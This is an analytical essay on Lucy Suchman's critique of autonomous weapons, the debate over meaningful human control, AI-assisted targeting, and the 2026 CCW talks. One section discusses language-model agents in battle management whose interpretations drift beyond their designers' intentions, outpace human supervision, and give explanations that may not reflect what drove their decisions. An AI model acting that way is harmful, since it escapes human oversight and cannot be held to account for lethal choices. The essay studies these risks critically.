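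Suchman left the 1987 text almost unaltered in the 2007 second edition because she believed its argument held equally well. She restated its central claim that instructions presuppose actions they cannot fully specify. She had also become more interested in how people come to draw the line between humans and machines than in whether the two differ.

But her argument counts against machines only if a machine can do no more than someone has specified. That was a fair assumption about expert systems, but it does not hold for language models. In 2021 Suchman still saw "notably little progress" towards machines capable of social interaction, but that judgement is now out of date. Chatbots can ask what a user means and accept a correction halfway through, and a confused user could now ask the copier where the other copies were. In Gross and Suchman, an interview from the same year, she said she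 always watched for developments that might radically change her argument and had found none, but language models are now a serious candidate.

### Agents that interpret for themselves

Critics of battle management now worry that a machine using a language model will interpret too much, whereas the copier's help system could hardly interpret anything. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on language models. These agents receive a goal in ordinary language, work out steps, use other software or sensors to carry them out, check the results and try again. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

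A commander might tell an agent that a hostage is in one of several trucks and ask which one. Older systems needed someone to program that goal in advance. The agent could search all the available sensor data for clues, such as a patch of colour matching the hostage's clothes. If a drone showed four vehicles, a patrol reported "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request was for a different number of trucks, the agent could treat the mismatch as a clue. It could also send another sensor to look. This flexibility answers much of the old complaint about rigid plans and fixed categories.

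Davidovic sees the same abilities as the problem. The agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. It turns the commander's intention into smaller goals and reorders them as things change, and its memory of earlier events affects how it interprets new ones. She argues that human judgement must be at least part of the explanation for a strike. If an agent has chosen and interpreted the evidence, the explanation lies mostly with the agent, even if an officer makes the final decision. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a solid alibi. She concludes that some of these agents, particularly those that combine sensor data or manage battles where lives are at stake, cannot be justified for the foreseeable future.

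One objection is that people design and test the agent beforehand, but she replies that its goals and memory may shift so much in use that their intentions no longer explain what it does. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it runs, but she replies that it would process far too much data for anyone to follow without another AI's help.

The argument may apply equally to human staff, who have always decided what to show commanders, and nobody says that this makes the commanders' judgement empty. The prosecutor can question the police officer, though, and a court can punish one who hid evidence. Davidovic also argues from principle and does not test such an agent against human analysts. She says it is unclear how far armies have gone in using these agents, and she finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle management platform from the American company Anduril, has a language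 model at its core. The Pentagon's intention is clear enough from its AI strategy of January 2026, which promises agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Davidovic does not cite Suchman, but the copier transcripts help to explain what would be new about an agent that interprets events as it goes. Suchman could fill in the fourth column because the copier's designers had decided in advance what each button press would mean. Nobody has decided in advance how such an agent will interpret events. The agent can give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what drove the decision, so a garden path would be harder to trace afterwards.

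Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and recommends, among other measures, better testing and some controls that no language model interprets. These fixed controls would restore part of the fourth column, since people could read them and know what they were for. They would also bring back some of the copier's problems, because a fixed rule takes effect only when the system detects the situation it was written for.

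## How does Suchman argue against autonomous weapons?

Suchman returned to military technology in the 2010s as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want limits on robotic weapons. A broader coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, calls for new international law to keep the use of force under human control. Much of the debate takes place in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 67 countries that had given their views at international meetings since 2013. Suchman advised the diplomats as an expert on how machines differ from people.

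### The Geneva briefing

On 12 April 2016 she spoke on a panel about what "autonomy" means. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman 2016), her paper for the delegates, she defined an autonomous weapon as a robotic system that, once activated, can select and attack human targets without further action by a person. She counted occupied buildings and vehicles as human targets. She excluded defensive systems that react to an unmistakable signal from an uncrewed device, such as an incoming missile.

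Her argument has four premises:

1. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military targets from civilians. This is the principle of distinction.
2. To do so, an attacker needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.
3. A machine can act on its own only under conditions that its designers have specified unambiguously.
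4. Nobody can fully specify the situations of combat in advance.

Suchman concluded that autonomous weapons could not reliably comply with the law and that states should prohibit them. The last premise of her argument extends her 1987 account of situated action. She thought the vagueness of orders and laws was useful because it lets one rule cover situations that the people who wrote it never imagined.

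The law does not define a civilian in a way that could be programmed into a machine. Suchman pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense, and that a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A camera or heat sensor may detect a person, but many combatants no longer wear uniforms. Face recognition only helps if the person is already in a database, and behavioural profiles produce false matches.

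Suppose a man walks out of a house that soldiers have been firing at. The law forbids them to attack him if he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A programmer could tell a weapon to hold its fire when it detects two raised hands or a white cloth. But a wounded man may be able to raise only one arm, a fighter may raise an arm to signal to someone behind him, and a farmer who lives there may not signal surrender because he was never fighting. The programmer can add a rule for each case, but every new rule will have its own exceptions. A soldier could misjudge the man too, but can shout to him and see how he responds.

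Suchman considered the reply that a machine could learn such things without being given rules, but answered that learning algorithms still depended on data in specified formats. Current models have made this answer obsolete, along with her 1987 argument, so her third premise no longer holds. Even so, a model might misjudge the man from a moving drone, through smoke, with an enemy trying to fool it. Suchman put the burden of proof on the weapons' supporters, and this demand has held up better than her view that the problem was probably unsolvable.

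Suchman drew two different conclusions in the briefing. In her numbered summary, she wrote that the lack of progress "raises serious doubts" about whether lawful autonomous weapons are feasible. A few lines later, she wrote that nobody can encode the necessary abilities, and that the weapons therefore violate the law. Her survey of existing machines supported the first conclusion but not the second, which would require showing that no future machine could have those abilities.

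She also extended David Parnas's argument about testing from missile defence to autonomous weapons. A simulation can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification fits a real war. She thought engineers could not run realistic trials of such weapons or gain experience of them in use. Armies are now gaining that experience in combat. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, a short essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, she reported that Ukrainian technologists confirmed in October 2023 that drones were identifying and attacking 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. She was wrong that realistic trials could not happen, though the weapons' errors in these trials harm people.

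Those drones also fit an objection in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a law article arguing that critics misunderstand the principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly. The principle forbids combatants to target civilians or attack indiscriminately. On this reading, a commander might comply by sending a weapon that recognises only tanks into an area without civilians, and the weapon would not need to be able to identify civilians. This is a good answer for tanks in open country, although a tank's crew can surrender too. But Suchman was mainly concerned with people like the man outside the house, and the answer works poorly for them.

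### Could a robot behave better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who presented research on the "ethical restraint" of lethal robots at an ICRC (Red Cross) expert meeting, has argued that robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers may shoot too soon out of fear or take revenge out of anger, but a robot feels neither and does not have to protect itself. It could let the man from the house come closer, because the army would lose only a machine if he turned out to be armed.

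Suchman's briefing does not mention Arkin, but it is relevant to a step in his argument. Freedom from fear helps an attacker act well on a correct judgement, but it does not make the judgement correct. A robot that feels no fear will still shoot a farmer if it mistakes him for a fighter.

Arkin's point about patience still matters, because a robot that can risk waiting doesn't need to be as certain at the start. The 1977 protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a machine might follow that rule more consistently than a frightened young soldier. But a robot that held its fire in every doubtful case would be of little use against fighters without uniforms, who would soon learn to make their status unclear. Its commanders would have to decide how much doubt to allow when it fired, and they would be under pressure to allow more.

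Suchman wrote that soldiers find it increasingly hard to tell combatants from civilians because battle zones no longer have clear boundaries, communication networks carry more noise along with more information, and automation leaves less time to assess a situation. These reasons support her view that the task is difficult, but they also weaken the contrast her argument needs between machines and soldiers, since soldiers may be unreliable at it too.

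Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, avoid this problem by arguing against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of combat better than people do. Suchman's 2016 argument would not apply to such weapons, because it depends on their inability to follow those rules.

### Who is in control?

Suchman's other argument from 2016 was about responsibility. In *Human–machine autonomies*, she and Jutta Weber, a scholar of science and technology, rejected the idea that growing military automation is an inevitable advance that everyone else can only watch. They also argued that autonomy depends on how people and machines are arranged, rather than belonging to either alone, so anyone judging a weapon should ask what each arrangement lets people do and whom others can hold responsible.

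A drone operator who has an hour to watch a building and can telephone troops nearby can judge whether to strike. The same operator with the same drone loses most of that ability when given twenty seconds to veto a target the software has chosen, yet an army could still say that a human was involved in both strikes.

Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to rule out the second arrangement. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces it to Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36, who proposed in 2013 that an operator should have enough information about the context and take a positive action to start each attack, and that the people involved should be accountable. The Center complains that Article 36 left much of this undefined. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was more specific and listed five arrangements:

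- A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
- A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
- A program selects the target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey thought that only the first, and possibly the second, gave people meaningful control. In the briefing, Suchman defined a weapon as autonomous when its design no longer requires human control over selecting and attacking targets. She treated this as a sharp boundary, since a treaty needs one. But the example of the hurried operator suggests that control can weaken gradually before a weapon reaches that boundary.

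Language can hide how much control people have given up. The briefing warned against phrases such as "sense, think and act", which could describe either a factory robot repeating one movement or a machine finding its way through a battle. In 2018 Suchman criticised an AI primer that the UN's disarmament research institute had produced for CCW delegates, because she thought it mystified the technology.

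Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that meaningful human control gives up much of what makes the weapons useful. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that human thinking can be slow and prone to mistakes, so requiring an operator to authorise each attack cancels the advantage of leaving that step to a machine. Jamming is another problem. In the briefing, Suchman quoted a Pentagon official, Melissa Flagg, who asked whether a well-tested robot that was in a battle zone and had been given its mission should be able to fire by itself if the enemy cut its communications.

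Suchman answered that real fighting is not as clear as Flagg's example. On speed, she repeated a complaint from the 1984 critique, that the military offers more automation as the solution to a shortage of time that automation helped create. She is probably right about this cycle, but one side cannot end it alone. A ship facing fifty incoming drones does not gain time by refusing to automate its guns. Her exception for defensive systems covers the ship, but not an army whose officers cannot respond as fast as its opponent attacks.

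### Hitting the wrong target accurately

From 2020, Suchman put more weight on how militaries decide whom to attack. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, she distinguished two meanings of accuracy, hitting the designated target and designating a legitimate one. Improving a weapon can't settle whether its target is legitimate. She argued that the US military uses its success at hitting designated targets to suggest that it also designates legitimate ones.

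Her main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in 2017 to automate the labelling of objects in drone video, as a first step towards automated detection in support of targeting. She thought this would speed up a targeting process that was already going wrong. American forces were increasingly targeting people based on their behaviour, their associations and records of their communications. They had also stretched the idea of an "imminent threat" until it no longer required evidence of a planned attack. In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan after air and ground forces with live drone video mistook them for a threat. Suchman cited the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who doubted that a sharper picture would help when the viewers already felt the people in it were dangerous.

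In 2016, Suchman argued that a machine cannot tell a combatant from a civilian. In her 2020 essay, she argued that even if the software labeled every truck and person correctly, a strike could still be wrong because the military had misjudged what made someone a threat. Better AI would therefore do less to address the second objection than the first.

Suchman returned to this in an April 2025 comment on "ground truth", the technical term for the labels that engineers treat as correct when they train and test a system. Suchman (2025) contrasted these labels with what is true for the people living in a place. If analysts have labelled innocent men as fighters, a system can score highly by repeating the error. She wrote that American and Israeli use of algorithmic targeting concerned her both "as a Jewish American" and because of her commitment to the laws of war. She had earlier written for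 the AI Now Institute about Habsora, or the Gospel, an Israeli system that generates targets in Gaza. She also noted Israel's position that its operations there were self-defence.

People misjudged the scene in Uruzgan seven years before Project Maven, so supporters of military AI can use the same example. Robert Work, who signed the memo that created Maven, made their case in 2021 as co-chair of a national commission on AI. He cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, in which misidentification had caused half of the strikes on non-combatants or other restricted targets. People had made all of those mistakes. Work hypothesized that AI would identify targets better, and said there was a moral imperative to pursue it.

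In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) answered that nobody had shown that AI would reduce these errors. She also mocked Work's claim that autonomous weapons would be lawful because nobody would design them to be indiscriminate. She was right to reject that claim, since a designer's good intentions do not make a weapon reliable. But her point about the lack of evidence does not refute Work, who had himself called the hypothesis unproven. His figures do not support it either. People made all the mistakes in the study because people chose all the targets, so it cannot show whether machines would make fewer.

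A fair comparison would give people and machines the same real scenes and count the errors of both. Suchman pointed out that the Pentagon's exercises instead use targets chosen beforehand. In her essay for Issues in Science and Technology, she added that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details outsiders would need to judge these systems. Because of this secrecy, Work's hypothesis remains untested in public, and Suchman lacks evidence for her own 2020 prediction that automated analysis "can only" make such operations worse. Some military AI might save lives, such as a program that checked target lists against an up-to-date map of schools.

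### Control over the decision to fight

Suchman went further in "Il/legal War", her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis 2025). She repeated the 2016 argument, still calling the problem unsolvable, but wrote that it had left open who is accountable when people use a weapon. She supported the demand for meaningful human control, but worried that making this demand means accepting war as something commanders can manage rationally and debating only how they do it. She wanted to extend control to the decision to go to war, which she thought should belong to the people in whose name a government fights.

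Suchman's example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help spying on UN delegates before a possible vote on the war. Gun hoped the leak would stop the invasion, but it went ahead despite huge protests, on the basis of false evidence about Iraqi weapons. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act, but dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to use it to examine whether the war was legal. Even if an operator in Iraq had had perfect information and unlimited time to consider each target, that would not have changed the decision to invade.

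That is a serious criticism of the narrower debate, but it is no longer specifically an argument against autonomous weapons, because it applies equally to a war fought with rifles. Public control does not guarantee restraint, because voters may support a war and may prefer to send machines if that keeps their own soldiers at home. Suchman called for stronger international institutions, more diplomacy and eventual demilitarisation, though she accepted in her essay on precision that there are valid reasons for military forces to exist. She has said much less about what a country should do in the meantime if its enemy is already using these weapons.

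### Iran and Zaporizhzhia

According to an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, US Central Command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 American war with Iran, and credited AI-assisted systems for the pace. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The article concludes that the military now lets AI make the most important choices about who dies.

The number of strikes is not enough to establish that, because many officers can review targets at once and planners may have prepared much of a list long before a war begins. The count also does not show how many targets the software proposed, how long anyone spent checking them or how many were mistakes. Discussing the war on a Lawfare podcast, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called AI targeting real and consequential, but stressed that it depends on surveillance, data, software and strike capacity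 that take decades and billions of dollars to build.

Software that helps people choose targets also falls outside Suchman's 2016 definition if a person still decides on each attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that such systems have received less attention than autonomous weapons. Suchman's later work applies better to them, because she asks whether the targets were legitimate and whether the people approving them had time to judge.

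The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is an example of what Suchman meant by accuracy against the wrong target if planners chose the building by mistake and the weapon hit it precisely. This would be true whether a person or a program made the mistake. To blame AI, an investigator would have to show that an AI system proposed the school or influenced the decision to attack it. Showing that AI was used elsewhere in the campaign would not be enough.

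A Russian drone reportedly killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. If the drone selected them itself, the case supports Suchman's 2016 warning about machines and distinction. If an operator guided it to them, a person either made the error or intended the attack. The deaths alone do not show which happened, and a single case could not show whether such drones kill civilians more often than human operators do.

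### The talks in 2026

The CCW's members had already struggled with definitions when Suchman addressed them. Acheson (2016) reported in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons* that many delegations called for clear definitions but seemed to favour ones so futuristic that they might never apply to a weapon anyone was building.

Ten years later, states were arguing over whether to negotiate at all. At the review conference in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the two countries weakened the text over several days. Under the version at about two in the morning on the last night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions".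 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, Stanciuc reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.
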